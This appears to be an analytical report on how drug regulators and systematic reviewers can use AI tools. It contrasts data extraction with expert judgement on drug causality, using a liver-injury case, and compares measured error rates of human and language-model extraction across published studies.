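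The principles are not binding. Infor.pl's *10 zasad dobrych praktyk stosowania AI do tworzenia leków* presents them as general guidance for manufacturers, applicants and regulators. If they are meant for regulators too, they are more directly relevant to the agencies' own tools than the FDA's draft guidance is. More specific rules may follow, since EMA (2026) reported in June that it was working on guidance about AI in clinical development and drug safety monitoring.

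### Systematic reviews and RAISE

Evidence reviewers have taken a similar approach. In 2025 Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which produce or publish systematic reviews, issued a joint position statement. In it, Flemyng (2025) and twelve co-authors tell reviewers that they may use AI if they can show that it will not compromise the rigour or integrity of their work. Reviewers should use it with human oversight and remain responsible for the result.

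Before using a tool, reviewers should consider who will use the review, how much error its conclusions can tolerate and how to reduce the risk. They can rely on published evaluations, especially of reviews with a similar scope, or pilot the tool on their own material. Flemyng and her co-authors call weighing these trade-offs the foundation of human oversight. On that reading, oversight includes deciding whether and how to use a tool, and does not necessarily require someone to check each output.

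The statement also considers how people perform without AI. In rapid reviews, one person often screens study abstracts alone, with an estimated 13 per cent risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study. An AI tool acting as a second screener could reduce that risk. Using AI as an extra check in this way is easier to justify than using it to replace an existing one.

The four organisations support the aims of RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis), a set of recommendations by more than 30 authors. In their presentation *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, Thomas and Hair of University College London distinguish validation, which shows whether a tool performs well enough for a specific review, from verification, which establishes whether its outputs are correct. They list data extraction, screening and quality assessment among the uses that need validation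 within the review. They require human verification for drafting text and translating search queries.

This supports checking less of a tool's extractions after a successful test. It also makes practical sense, because a reviewer can count how many extractions are right, whereas a drafted paragraph may mislead in ways that no score captures. But Thomas and Hair want human oversight of all AI use, including extraction, and call AI "a companion, not a replacement".

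Under their framework, reviewers can use the tool if the evidence is strong and the risks are manageable, use it with extra monitoring if there are gaps, or not use it. When deciding what performance is acceptable, they should consider the impact of errors and the degree of human oversight. This is the same trade-off as in Annex 22.

The joint statement gives no numerical threshold, and neither do Thomas and Hair, who acknowledge that the field has not agreed on what level of performance is good enough. They cite an April 2026 protocol for a Cochrane study that will evaluate semi-automated methods within reviews. That study may provide some of the missing evidence.

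### How much testing justifies how much less checking

These texts do not specify how much testing is needed to justify a given reduction in checking. Draft Annex 22, for example, calls for enough test data to give "adequate statistical confidence" but does not define adequate. Advocates of full checking can reasonably object that a rule to check everything is clear, while a promise to check in proportion to risk could justify almost any amount of checking. A company under pressure to save money might decide that its tool was reliable enough after a small and easy test.

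Supporters reply that the right threshold depends on the task, and that a single one would be too strict for some tasks and dangerously lax for others.

This is a good answer to anyone who wants one number for all uses, but each use still needs its own. Draft Annex 22, for example, requires a company to set and approve its acceptance criteria before it tests a model, so an inspector can ask why the company chose those criteria and whether the model met them. Under the joint statement on systematic reviews, which is less demanding, reviewers should justify their use of AI when they write the protocol, but the statement's template does not call for a passing score.

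Who chooses the criterion also matters. A manufacturer saves money if it sets a lenient one, but the FDA encourages companies to discuss their plans before testing, and can object. Under either draft, a regulator that uses AI in its own reviews has no such outside scrutiny. If the FDA wanted to check fewer of Elsa's extractions, it could choose the criterion, run the test and judge the result itself. Publishing the criterion before the test and the error rate afterwards would let others judge whether the reduction was justified.

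## The case for keeping scientific judgement with experts

An agency can set a passing score for an AI tool only if someone can tell which of its answers are right. People who want scientific judgement to stay with experts argue that often no one can tell this for questions about cause or about benefit and risk, and that accuracy isn't all that matters in answering them. They can still accept that staff should check fewer of a tool's extractions once it has proved reliable in tests, but they object to letting the tool, or a person who merely approves its draft, decide what the facts mean.

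### From a blood test to a decision

The trial of the blood-pressure drug found raised liver enzymes in 12 of 400 patients. Suppose one of them is a 58-year-old woman. Her ALT, an enzyme that leaks from injured liver cells, peaks at 410 units per litre, against the laboratory's upper limit of normal of 40. Her bilirubin, a pigment that a healthy liver clears from the blood, peaks at 3.0 milligrams per decilitre, against a limit of 1.2. Copying these figures is extraction, and anyone who doubts them can check the laboratory report.

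The next step is to apply Hy's law, a rule named after Hyman Zimmerman, who observed that patients often died when a drug had injured their liver and it could no longer clear bilirubin. In *Drug-Induced Liver Injury* (2009), FDA asks companies to list every patient with ALT (or a related enzyme, AST) above three times the upper limit, bilirubin at least twice the limit, and alkaline phosphatase below twice the limit. A high alkaline phosphatase would suggest a blocked bile duct. The woman's ALT is about ten times the limit and her bilirubin is 2.5 times. If her alkaline phosphatase is normal, she meets all three conditions, which a spreadsheet could check.

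She still isn't a confirmed Hy's law case, because something else may explain the injury. Her doctors have to consider viral hepatitis, alcohol, gallstones, heart failure and other medicines, including herbal products that patients may not mention unless asked. Suppose she tests negative for hepatitis A, B and C but had taken a herbal sleeping remedy with unknown ingredients for two weeks. Two specialists might disagree about whether the trial drug or the remedy caused the injury.

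According to the FDA, no finding, even from a liver biopsy, makes it certain that a drug injured a patient's liver. Stopping the drug may not settle the question, since test results can worsen for weeks afterwards. If the patient stays on it and recovers, the liver may have adapted to a drug that did injure it. Giving the drug again could cause a more severe reaction, and if there were no reaction, the patient might have become tolerant.

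The drug's estimated risk depends on which specialist is right. The FDA estimates that liver injuries that are fatal or require a transplant occur at roughly a tenth of the rate of Hy's law cases. One true case in 400 patients would therefore suggest about one such injury in 4,000, or 250 if a million people took the drug. An estimate from a single case could easily be several times too high or too low. If the remedy caused the injury, the trial contains no Hy's law case, although 400 patients are too few for that to be very reassuring.

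Officials must then decide whether the drug is worth approving. Patients for whom nothing else works might accept a one in 4,000 risk of liver failure, while those with several safe alternatives probably wouldn't. Better data would make the estimate more precise, but people would still have to decide how many liver failures they would accept to prevent a given number of strokes.

The FDA wants companies to report a potential Hy's law case promptly, before they have excluded other causes of the liver injury. This already separates applying the rule from judging the cause, so a tool could raise the alert without determining what injured the patient.

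### Judgements without an answer key

An agency can test an extraction tool by comparing its outputs with the source documents, but it can usually test a tool that judges causes only against other people's opinions. *Trust but Verify* (2024), an account of AI in the FDA's drug safety work, describes how the agency's reviewers created a reference set by rating reports on how likely the drug was to have caused the adverse event. A tool could match 95 per cent of those ratings and still repeat the reviewers' mistakes.

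Reports of suspected side effects often contain incomplete or imprecise information about the dose, the timing and the patient's other illnesses, as *Expert-referenced evaluation of large language models for primary suspect drug identification* points out. If nobody recorded when a patient started a herbal remedy, even a more accurate tool can't extract the date.

The best objection is that later evidence sometimes shows whether a judgement was right. Clinical trials of dilevalol, another blood-pressure drug, produced two Hy's law cases in about 1,000 patients. The drug was not approved in the United States, and a study in Portugal, where it was on sale, found fatal liver injury. An agency could give a tool the trial data for many past drugs and count how often it correctly predicted which ones later harmed patients. This test would be worth running, though it couldn't settle what happened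 to any one patient.

The historical record is incomplete, however. After a single Hy's law case in the trials of tasosartan, also a blood-pressure drug, the FDA asked for data on many more patients. Development ended, so nobody found out what the drug would have done in wider use. The FDA wrote in 2009 that it knew of no drug with Hy's law cases that had later proved safe for the liver in a larger population. But drugs dropped in development, like tasosartan, never reached a larger population, so false alarms could have gone unnoticed.

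### How much evidence is enough

Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that this decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. He thought people should demand more evidence before concluding that a drug is free of a lethal dose of poison than before concluding that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

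Heather Douglas argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that scientists face the same choice earlier, when they select methods and describe their data. In one of her examples, pathologists looked at the same slides of rat livers from a study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, and disagreed about which showed tumours. Counting the doubtful slides as tumours risks exaggerating the danger, and leaving them out risks understating it.

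The two specialists in the liver case face a similar choice. If they wrongly blame the trial drug, patients may lose a useful medicine, and if they wrongly blame the herbal remedy, a harmful drug may reach the market. John Senior, an FDA scientist, warned in Pharmaceutical Approvals Monthly's *FDA Open To Revising Guidance On Drug-Induced Liver Injury* that good drugs can be blamed if companies don't fully explore other explanations.

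The painkiller bromfenac shows how hard it can be to weigh these errors. In its trials, two of 1,195 patients had raised bilirubin as well as raised enzymes. The FDA approved the drug in July 1997 for short-term use only, and the label recommended no more than ten days. Doctors also prescribed it to arthritis patients for longer. Within six months the agency was receiving reports of severe liver failure, and all the severe cases involved more than ten days' use. The FDA knew about the two patients when it approved the drug, but it had to judge whether a limit on the label would be enough protection. It could not have learned from any figure in the dossier how doctors would prescribe the drug.

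Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, made the classic objection to Rudner in 1956. He argued that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let others decide what to do. A tool could then report a 70 per cent probability that the trial drug injured the woman, and the agency could publish the probability at which it will act. That might be fairer than letting each expert apply a private threshold. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports 70 per cent has accepted the claim that the probability is 70 per cent, and has had to decide that the evidence for that claim is good enough.

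Jeffrey's objection still partly succeeds. Hy's law shows that people can agree on cut-offs in advance and let others apply them, and an agency could set a stricter threshold for a headache pill than for a cancer drug. Inductive risk is therefore a good reason for people to choose the trade-off, but not for an expert to make it afresh in every case. It also gives liver specialists no special authority over the choice, because they know more than patients about bilirubin but not about how much risk a patient should be willing to take.

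### What US law assigns to qualified people

US drug law's central test of whether a medicine works depends on expert judgement. Under 21 U.S.C. 355(d), the government must refuse to approve a new drug if it lacks "substantial evidence" that it will have its claimed effect. This evidence must come from adequate and well-controlled investigations by experts with the scientific training and experience to evaluate the drug's effectiveness. Such experts must be able to "fairly and responsibly" conclude from the results that the drug will work as claimed.

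Congress defined the standard of evidence for a drug's effectiveness by what qualified people would conclude. An advocate of expert judgement can argue from this that no accuracy score can replace that standard. The definition covers how good the evidence must be but not how officials must assess it, so an official could read an AI-written analysis and decide that qualified experts could reach the same conclusion. Because the definition concerns effectiveness, it also doesn't settle who should decide whether a drug injured someone's liver. Congress could also change the statute.

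Another part of the same section is more explicit about who must decide. After approval, the FDA can order a company to study a serious risk or change the drug's safety labelling, but the law requires "individuals" at or above the level of those empowered to approve a drug, such as division directors, to make these determinations. This seems to rule out a program as the decision-maker, which supports the claim that qualified people must make certain decisions, but it doesn't prevent a division director from adopting a program's recommendation.

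### Giving reasons and answering for them

A company that loses years of work, or a patient who suffers harm, can reasonably expect someone to explain the decision. When the FDA approves a drug with a new active ingredient, it must publish a summary of what each reviewing discipline concluded, including disagreements within the team and how the team resolved them. The published file also names the staff who took part in the decision and agreed to be named. Neither the reviewer nor her managers may alter a scientific review once it is final.

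When the FDA refuses a drug, it must give the company written notice of an opportunity for a hearing, under the eCFR's *Refusal to approve an NDA*. The company can then appeal to a federal court. In a 1972 case published by Justia, the court considered whether the record adequately supported the commissioner's finding that a drug lacked substantial evidence. Judges can review such a finding only if the agency has set out its evidence and reasons.

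The best objection is that people can answer for conclusions they did not draft. A division director already answers for the work of many reviewers. A language model can also generate a written rationale, perhaps a fuller one than a busy specialist would write.

The reasons a model gives may not describe how it arrived at its answer. If a director asks a reviewer why she dismissed the herbal remedy, the reviewer can say what she considered, and her reputation can suffer if she is wrong. People also invent reasons after the fact, so this difference is smaller than it seems. Accountability does require the official who signs to know the case well enough to defend the conclusion without the tool. If she does, it matters less who wrote the first draft.

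### The FDA's position on causality

In Pink Sheet's *AI and Adverse Events*, which appeared by June 2024, FDA officials said that assessing whether a drug caused an adverse event still required human expertise and judgement. Robert Ball, a drug safety official, said AI was not yet ready to replace people in work on individual case safety reports, each of which describes one patient's suspected side effect.

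*Trust but Verify* explains that reviewers who assess causality have to consider how many facts in a report relate to one another, and they use clinical knowledge that may not be in the report. The reviewers were more comfortable with an AI tool for finding duplicate reports. Most said they were likely or very likely to use it, and they had medium to high confidence in its output. Two reports of the same event usually share details such as dates and ages, so a reviewer can compare them point by point.

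The officials used the words "still" and "not yet" about the tools of 2024, and better tools could change their minds. Their position differs from the view that experts should keep the judgement however accurate the tools become. *Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment* likewise calls language models' performance in this area "still suboptimal" and cites poor prompts and a lack of specialist training data as possible reasons, both of which developers may be able to fix.

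The FDA does not appear to have issued a newer statement on causality. The closest is probably Steven Musser's remark in May 2026 that current tools don't interpret the quality of evidence.

### How often experts disagree

Experts' disagreements are the most serious evidence against relying on their judgement. Assessors of individual cases mostly use clinical judgement, either alone or with a standard scale, according to *AI for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance*. One widely used scale, from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, has standard criteria, but raters still have to interpret them. This makes the results subjective, and they vary between raters, according to *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality*.

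*Benchmarking Human-AI Collaboration for Common Evidence Appraisal Tools*, an April 2024 preprint by Woelfle, Hirt and colleagues, examined a related task, the appraisal of published studies. It compared people and five language models on three appraisal tools. PRISMA is a checklist of what a systematic review should report, AMSTAR assesses how rigorous the review's methods were, and PRECIS-2 rates from 1 to 5 how closely a clinical trial resembles ordinary medical care. The researchers used 112 systematic reviews and 56 trials that two people had already rated separately before agreeing on a consensus, and measured how often each person and each model matched that consensus.

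| Scale | Individual people | Individual models |
|---|---|---|
| PRISMA | 89–90% | 63–70% |
| AMSTAR | 89% | 53–74% |
| PRECIS-2 | 73–75% | 38–55% |

If the consensus kept every rating on which the two people had already agreed, these figures imply that they disagreed on between 27 and 52 per cent of the PRECIS-2 ratings and on about 11 to 22 per cent of ratings on the other two scales. The comparison favours the people, because each of them had helped set the consensus that served as the answer key.

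The models date from 2023 and early 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The way the researchers combined people and models is of more lasting interest. They accepted a rating when one person and one model agreed, and otherwise referred the item to a second person. On PRISMA and AMSTAR, the accepted ratings matched the consensus 89 to 96 per cent of the time, and the second person would have had to rate only 25 to 35 per cent of the items. On PRECIS-2, where people disagreed most, the match fell to between 80 and 86 per cent, and the second person would still have had to rate more than 70 per cent of the items.

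A tool that always blames herbal remedies may be consistently wrong, so treating every case alike is not enough reason to give such judgements to one, even when experts disagree. Their disagreement weakens any claim that an expert's conclusion is right because an expert reached it. It also suggests that a difficult judgement needs two experts working separately, which costs more than the single reviewer an agency may have in mind.

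The consistency of AI tools may depend on the type of question. In March 2026, Siebers and Frantz had a DeepSeek model answer the same 44 questions eight times about a published paper describing a computer simulation of shop staff (*Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants*, 2026). They scored how similar the eight answers to each question were, with 1 as the maximum.

The model scored 0.921 on the one administrative question, which asked for the paper's publication details, and averaged 0.750 on questions about what data the paper used. It averaged 0.551 on questions that asked for an explanation and 0.586 on five reflective questions about the quality of the paper's reporting. Siebers and Frantz suggest that people lightly review the answers to factual and descriptive questions and concentrate on the rest. They also suggest that reviewers can use variation in answers between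 runs to spot a gap or an ambiguity in the source.

The study covers one paper from outside medicine, and the 0.921 score comes from a single question. The score measures how similar the texts are, not whether they are correct, so a model that gave the right explanation in eight different wordings would score less than 1. The result fits the pattern in the 2024 study, in which both people and models did worse on the more interpretive scale, but this study is too small to set a rule for regulators.

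### Where extraction already involves judgement

Extraction and judgement are harder to separate in practice than the definitions suggest. Suppose a form has one box for the woman's ALT, and her results were 38 before treatment, 130 in week 4, 410 in week 8 and 60 in week 12. A tool that enters 60 copies a correct figure from the report but omits the 410 that shows the injury. To prevent this, someone has to decide that the box should record the peak. Even then, the report may not contain the true peak, because ALT can rise and fall within days and the highest value may have come between two tests.

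The two peaks may also fall on different days, since bilirubin usually rises a few days to weeks after the enzymes do, according to the FDA. A program that looks for both abnormalities in the same blood sample could miss a real case, while one that accepts any two results from a year-long trial could count two unrelated illnesses as one case. Someone who knows the liver has to choose the interval allowed between the two results, and the program can then apply it mechanically.

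For whole trials, too, an accurate extraction is only useful if the right measure was chosen. The FDA states that changes in a group's average enzyme level are not informative and asks instead how many patients exceeded three, five, ten and twenty times the limit. A few severe injuries can disappear in an average over hundreds of healthy patients, so a tool could extract both groups' averages perfectly and still give the reviewer nothing useful.

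People can get apparently simple questions wrong too. One question in the Siebers and Frantz study was about the purpose of the simulation. An earlier report written by people gave it as "prediction", whereas the DeepSeek model answered "explanation and description" and quoted the paper in support. The researchers judged the model to be right, and Siebers was well placed to know because he had co-written the simulation paper. A reviewer who had assumed the human answer was correct would have marked the model wrong.

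A tool's summary can also influence the expert's conclusion. The FDA asks companies for a narrative of each possible Hy's law case, covering the patient's history, medicines, test results and likely diagnosis. Suppose an AI tool drafts the woman's narrative, opens with the herbal remedy and mentions in the last paragraph that her enzymes began to rise before she took it. Every statement could be accurate, and the narrative might still lead a specialist to blame the remedy when the original records would have led them to blame the drug. Comparing each fact with its source would not reveal the problem, because the fault is in the order and emphasis.

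An agency can reduce this risk by having the specialist read the records and write down her own view before she sees the draft. The human ratings in the study by Woelfle and colleagues were independent in this way because the raters finished before the models began. This takes time, so an agency might reserve it for cases that could decide an approval. It would also give specialists regular practice in judging cases for themselves, a skill they might otherwise lose.

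### A test for sorting questions

One way to tell whether a question calls for extraction or judgement is to imagine two competent people who read the same document and give different answers. If someone could use the document to show that one of them is wrong, the question calls for extraction. Otherwise, it calls for judgement.

If one person records the woman's peak ALT as 410 and the other as 140, they can check the laboratory report to see which is correct. They can also use it to check whether she met the numerical cut-offs, if they agree on which blood tests to count. If they don't, they need to agree on the definition before anyone can test a tool against it.

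The report does not settle whether the trial drug injured her. The specialist who blames the herbal remedy and the one who blames the drug can both cite it accurately. If a stored blood sample later tested positive for hepatitis E, for example, both would have to reconsider. Without such new evidence, an agency can check whether a tool has copied the evidence correctly, but it cannot judge whether the tool's verdict on the cause is right.

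## How often people and AI tools extract data wrongly

Researchers have mostly measured errors in data extracted from published trials rather than regulatory dossiers. They have also used different scoring rules, so two tools with the same score may not be equally accurate.

### Human error rates

People who extract data for systematic reviews make many errors. *EviSearch* (2026), which describes an AI extraction system, cites a large audit of meta-analyses (studies that pool the numerical results of earlier ones). The auditors could not reproduce the extracted data for 17 per cent of trials. The paper also cites a 2017 review of the research that reported error rates of up to 50 per cent.

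According to *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, a talk for Cochrane (Gartlehner, 2025), the second figure means that up to half of the studies in systematic reviews had at least one extraction error. One error is enough to put a study in that group, so the share of values that are wrong can be much lower. If an extractor copied 40 values from each study and got 1.7 per cent of them wrong, about half of the studies would contain an error.

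Gartlehner also collected error rates of 34 to 36 per cent when one person extracted the data alone, 16 to 24 per cent when a second person verified the work, and 14 to 16 per cent when two people extracted the data independently. He doesn't say what the percentages are shares of, so they are more useful for comparing the methods than for predicting how many values will be wrong.

### AI extraction with a human check

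Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, ran two extraction processes side by side within six systematic reviews, on topics ranging from hospital-acquired infections to support for bereaved people. In one process a person extracted the data, in the other Claude did, and in both a person then verified the data, with the human-only process using a second person for this. Adjudicators who did not know which process had produced each answer compared the two sets and consulted the journal article where they differed.

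The reviews yielded 9,341 data elements from 63 studies.

| Measure | AI plus human check | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Sensitivity (recall) | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Positive predictive value (precision) | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Missed data | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Data put in the wrong place | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Wrong calculations | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Fabricated data | 0.8% | 0.5% |
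| Median time per study | 84 minutes | 125 minutes |

A major error was one that could lead to a wrong conclusion if left uncorrected. The AI-assisted process made roughly 190 fewer errors than the two people did, but only about 20 fewer major ones. The confidence intervals for the major error rates overlap (2.2 to 2.8 per cent and 2.4 to 3.1 per cent), so the two processes may be equally prone to major errors.

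The intervals may also be too narrow. Their width is about right for 9,341 independent elements, but elements from the same article share a layout and an extractor, so their errors probably cluster.

Error rates varied more between reviews than between methods in interim results for two reviews, which Gartlehner (2024) presented in an earlier version of his talk, *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*. In a review about preventing mental disorders in young people, the AI-assisted process got 5.5 per cent of elements wrong and the human-only process 6.5 per cent. In a review about bereavement, the figures were 13.6 and 15.4 per cent. An agency that assumed the overall average of 9 per cent applied to its own documents could therefore be badly wrong.

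The time saved also varied, with a median of 41 minutes per study. In a review of tobacco prevention, the time fell from 113 minutes to 45. But in a review of nerve blocks for pain after heart and chest surgery, the AI-assisted process took 85 minutes and the human-only process took 60. The researchers say they had trouble tracking time consistently.

Both processes ended with a human check, so the study supports replacing the first of two human extractors with AI if the second still verifies the output. It doesn't support dropping that check, because the 9.0 per cent error rate was measured after a person had corrected Claude's work. The AI-assisted data still contained about 75 fabricated elements. The human-only data had about 47, so people also record things that aren't in the source.

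The team used Claude 2.1, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which date from 2023 and 2024. Newer models may make fewer errors, but the final error rate also depends on how many errors the human checker catches.

The preprint *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* concluded that a language model "can improve accuracy". The published article concluded only that AI assistance may offer a viable, more efficient alternative to human-only extraction. The later wording fits the data better, because the gain in accuracy of two percentage points is small compared with the differences between reviews.

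### Unchecked output by type of data

Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2025), in *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?*, tested language models without having anyone correct the output. They made an answer key by extracting data by hand from 58 randomised trials in six meta-analyses on high blood pressure, diabetes and orthopaedics. They then gave the papers to Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3 and GPT-4o mini, first with a general prompt. They also tried asking each model to review its own answers, merging the three models' answers, and writing a tailored prompt that named the outcomes each meta-analysis needed.

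Most of what the models extracted was right, but they left a lot out. Missing data made up 88 per cent of errors. Another 10 per cent were wrong values, such as a control group recorded as 32 people instead of 17. The table gives the range across the three models and the targets Li and colleagues proposed for each type of data.

| Type of data | Recall, general prompt | Recall, tailored prompt | Precision, tailored prompt | Target recall | Target precision |
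|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study information | 52–75% | 76–84% | 75–89% | 80% | 90% |
| Quality assessment | 70–76% | 73–78% | 86–95% | 85% | 95% |
| Statistical results | 21–45% | 38–76% | 81–95% | 90% | 95% |

Even the best model with a tailored prompt missed about a quarter of the statistical results, which include group sizes, effect sizes and side effects.

Li and colleagues used these results to propose three tiers of automation. Tier 1 is study information, such as where a trial took place and who took part. Reviewers could accept this automatically unless the model reported low confidence. Tier 2 is quality assessment, where a model can find relevant passages and suggest a rating but a person has to interpret them. Tier 3 is statistical results, where a person must confirm every data point.

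The tiers are a sensible ranking of how much harm an error would do to a meta-analysis, but the benchmark doesn't show that reviewers can safely stop checking any tier. Across the six meta-analyses combined, no combination of model and prompt met both targets for any type of data. Grok came closest, with 84 per cent recall and 89 per cent precision on study information.

A drug regulator would also have to change which data belong in each tier. Li and colleagues treat the characteristics of a trial's participants as background information in which small errors are acceptable. But if a trial excluded people with kidney disease, a regulator may need that fact to decide what information about such patients to put on the label for doctors.

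Tailoring the prompt raised recall by an average of 14.8 percentage points, whereas asking a model to review its own answers added only 1.8. *EviStreams* (2026), a study of extraction from four sets of clinical papers, similarly found that changing the model shifted F1 scores by only a few points, and that how people specified the task mattered far more. When an agency tests a tool, the results therefore depend partly on the agency's own instructions.

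Gemini graded all the answers in Li's benchmark, including its own, which could have biased the scores. However, two people graded a sample of 900 fields without seeing Gemini's grades, and they agreed with 96 per cent of them. The models are also old now, and GPT-4o mini was small even then. The researchers expected newer models to do better.

### Elicit and ChatGPT

Two studies of Elicit, a commercial AI research assistant, seem to contradict each other. Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, ran Elicit and ChatGPT (using GPT-4o) on 30 articles in July 2024 and compared the output with human double extraction. Elicit's precision and recall were both 92 per cent, and ChatGPT's were 91 and 89 per cent. Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues (2025), in *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and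 Human Reviewers*, ran Elicit on 20 trials in August and September 2024. They judged that only half of its 140 answers were at least as complete as the human ones, while 46 per cent lacked important information and 4 per cent were different or wrong.

Differences in scoring probably explain much of the gap. If an article reported liver problems in 12 patients on a drug and 4 on placebo, and the tool gave only the 12, Helms Andersen and colleagues would have counted the answer as correct because they allowed one missing value. Bianchi and colleagues would probably have rated it "partially equal". Without the allowance, Elicit's answers were complete in 80 of 90 cases (89 per cent) and ChatGPT's in 76 (84 per cent).

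The allowance was reasonable because Helms Andersen and colleagues were testing AI as a second extractor, and the first, a person, would already have recorded the missing value. The same rule would be far too lenient for a tool whose output nobody checks. *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* tested AI in the same role and reported 92.4 per cent agreement with human reviewers and an error rate of 5.2 per cent. When AI is the second extractor, a person still extracts every item, so people do more work than in the AI-assisted process that Gartlehner and colleagues tested.

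Both studies of Elicit found it weaker on results than on descriptions. Helms Andersen and colleagues asked Elicit and ChatGPT for one variable tied to the review's main outcome. Elicit gave all the relevant data in 22 of 30 cases and ChatGPT in 21. Bianchi and colleagues rated 19 of Elicit's 20 answers about treatment effects as incomplete, although their human reference data came from summaries that varied in detail. At the time, Elicit could not read figures such as flowcharts. Its developers have since added features, and the company now claims 96 per cent accuracy for methods, participants and interventions, a claim that does not cover results.

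The two tools both got the same item wrong in only 4 of 90 cases, and they made an identical error only once. This suggests that reviewers could find many errors by running two tools and looking for disagreements.

### Unchecked output from newer models

Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) tried this approach with two more recent models in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini*. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro separately extracted 48 fields from each of eight studies of repeat knee-ligament surgery in children and adolescents. The researchers graded the uncorrected output. Both models were fully correct in 315 of the 384 fields, or 82 per cent, and both were wrong in 15. Each model alone was fully correct in about 85 per cent.

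The researchers' main result is that at least one model was fully correct in 365 fields (95.1 per cent), but their table adds up to only 339 (88.3 per cent). Neither figure measures how accurate the output would be without a check, because when the models disagree, someone still has to find out which is right.

A reviewer could instead accept the answers on which the models agree. The two gave the same correct or partly correct answer in 342 fields. A reviewer who accepted all of these and checked only the other 42 would have missed at least 27 incomplete answers, about 8 per cent of those accepted. The number would be higher if the models also gave some identical wrong answers. Most of the incomplete answers lacked a minor detail such as a range. The researchers thought the omissions would not change how anyone interpreted the results, but the missing figure might matter to a statistician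 who needed it to pool the studies.

Performance again depended on the type of data. Both models were right in all 32 fields that identified the study, such as its first author and journal, but in only 44 of the 64 fields about the repeat operation. Often a model had assigned a technique from the first operation to the second, or the reverse. Such an error is hard to spot because the technique does appear in the paper.

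This was a small test on one surgical topic. The person who graded the answers had also approved the answer key and knew the answers came from AI.

Other 2026 results are in the same range or lower. *OpenExtract* (Achterberg, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) reports precision and recall above 80 per cent for its extraction tool in one review of digital health. *ReviewPilot* (2026) applies a stricter test to a system of several cooperating AI agents. An answer counts only if it fully matches the reference and comes with at least one excerpt that appears in the paper. The system met this standard for 70 to 71 per cent of items, compared with 53 to 56 per cent for a single prompt. A person would still have to read the excerpt to see whether it supports the answer.

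None of these studies repeats the comparison by Gartlehner and colleagues with newer models. A June 2026 protocol, *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction*, describes a plan to do so with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two teams will extract data from the same 100 randomly selected trials of children's health in Canada, one using the model and a human checker and the other using two people. The researchers will also ask Claude to find and correct its own errors, which would give more direct evidence on whether a human check is necessary.

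### Errors in the answer key

Human extraction is often wrong, although studies of accuracy usually treat it as the right answer. Before the six reviews, Gartlehner and his colleagues tested Claude 2 on 160 data elements from ten published trials. Claude made six errors, including a major one in which it gave the wrong dose and invented data for a treatment group. Comparing its output with the human reference also revealed 21 minor errors in the reference. For instance, someone had entered a standard deviation of 1.1 years instead of 11.1, and the proportion of women in a placebo group as 39.6 per cent instead of 60.4.

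Errors in the reference can make a tool look less accurate than it is. If a tool extracts 980 of 1,000 values correctly but the reference is wrong for 30 of those 980, the tool will score 95 per cent when its true accuracy is 98 per cent. But if the tool repeats a human error in the reference, the scoring will count its wrong answer as correct.

Adjudication solves only part of this problem. Gartlehner and colleagues corrected the reference when an adjudicator found the human extraction was wrong, but the adjudicators consulted the article when the two processes disagreed. An error that both made would probably have gone unnoticed, so the true error rates may be higher than 9 and 11 per cent. The 2026 protocol has the same weakness, since the adjudicator will not check answers on which the teams agree.

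Sometimes two different answers are both right. The two processes in the Gartlehner study disagreed on 22.8 per cent of elements, but their error rates add up to 20.0 per cent, so on at least 2.8 per cent of elements they differed and neither was wrong. Gartlehner gives the example of one team extracting results for everyone assigned to a treatment and the other only for those who followed the protocol. Both figures can be in the article, and the instructions did not specify which to use.

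### The Cochrane survey

In June 2025, 92 people with an interest in evidence synthesis told Cochrane how accurate it should be when reviewers use AI. *Understanding expectations for evidence synthesis when using AI* (Flemyng, 2025) reports a figure of 95 per cent for data extraction with AI.

Both processes in the Gartlehner study exceeded 95 per cent on positive predictive value, but neither reached it on accuracy or sensitivity. It isn't clear which measure the respondents had in mind, as Flemyng doesn't specify one and notes that some people were confused about what precision and recall meant. She also doesn't say whether the 95 per cent is a mean or a median.

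The respondents may also have expected more of AI than of people. For the precision of literature searches, their figures were 70 to 72.5 per cent for people alone and 75 to 80 per cent with AI. Flemyng gives no human-only figure for data extraction. An agency that required 95 per cent accuracy from everyone would also have to reject the work of the two people in the Gartlehner study, who were 89 per cent accurate. Under a rule like the one in draft Annex 22, that a model must do at least as well as the process it replaces, the pass mark would be 89 per cent, and AI with a human check would pass.

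The respondents also supported using AI only if it caused no errors that affected a review's findings. By that standard, the rate of major errors matters more than overall accuracy, and a rate of 2.5 per cent is hard to defend even if people do no better.

### From journal articles to dossiers

None of the studies described above tested a tool on a regulatory submission, a drug label or a safety report. One reason to expect more errors on such documents is that a model's training data may have included the published trials later used to test it. Gartlehner warns that the model could then reproduce data it has memorised, and nobody knows how much this inflates the scores. A confidential dossier for a new drug is very unlikely to have been in the training data, so the model would have to rely entirely on reading it.

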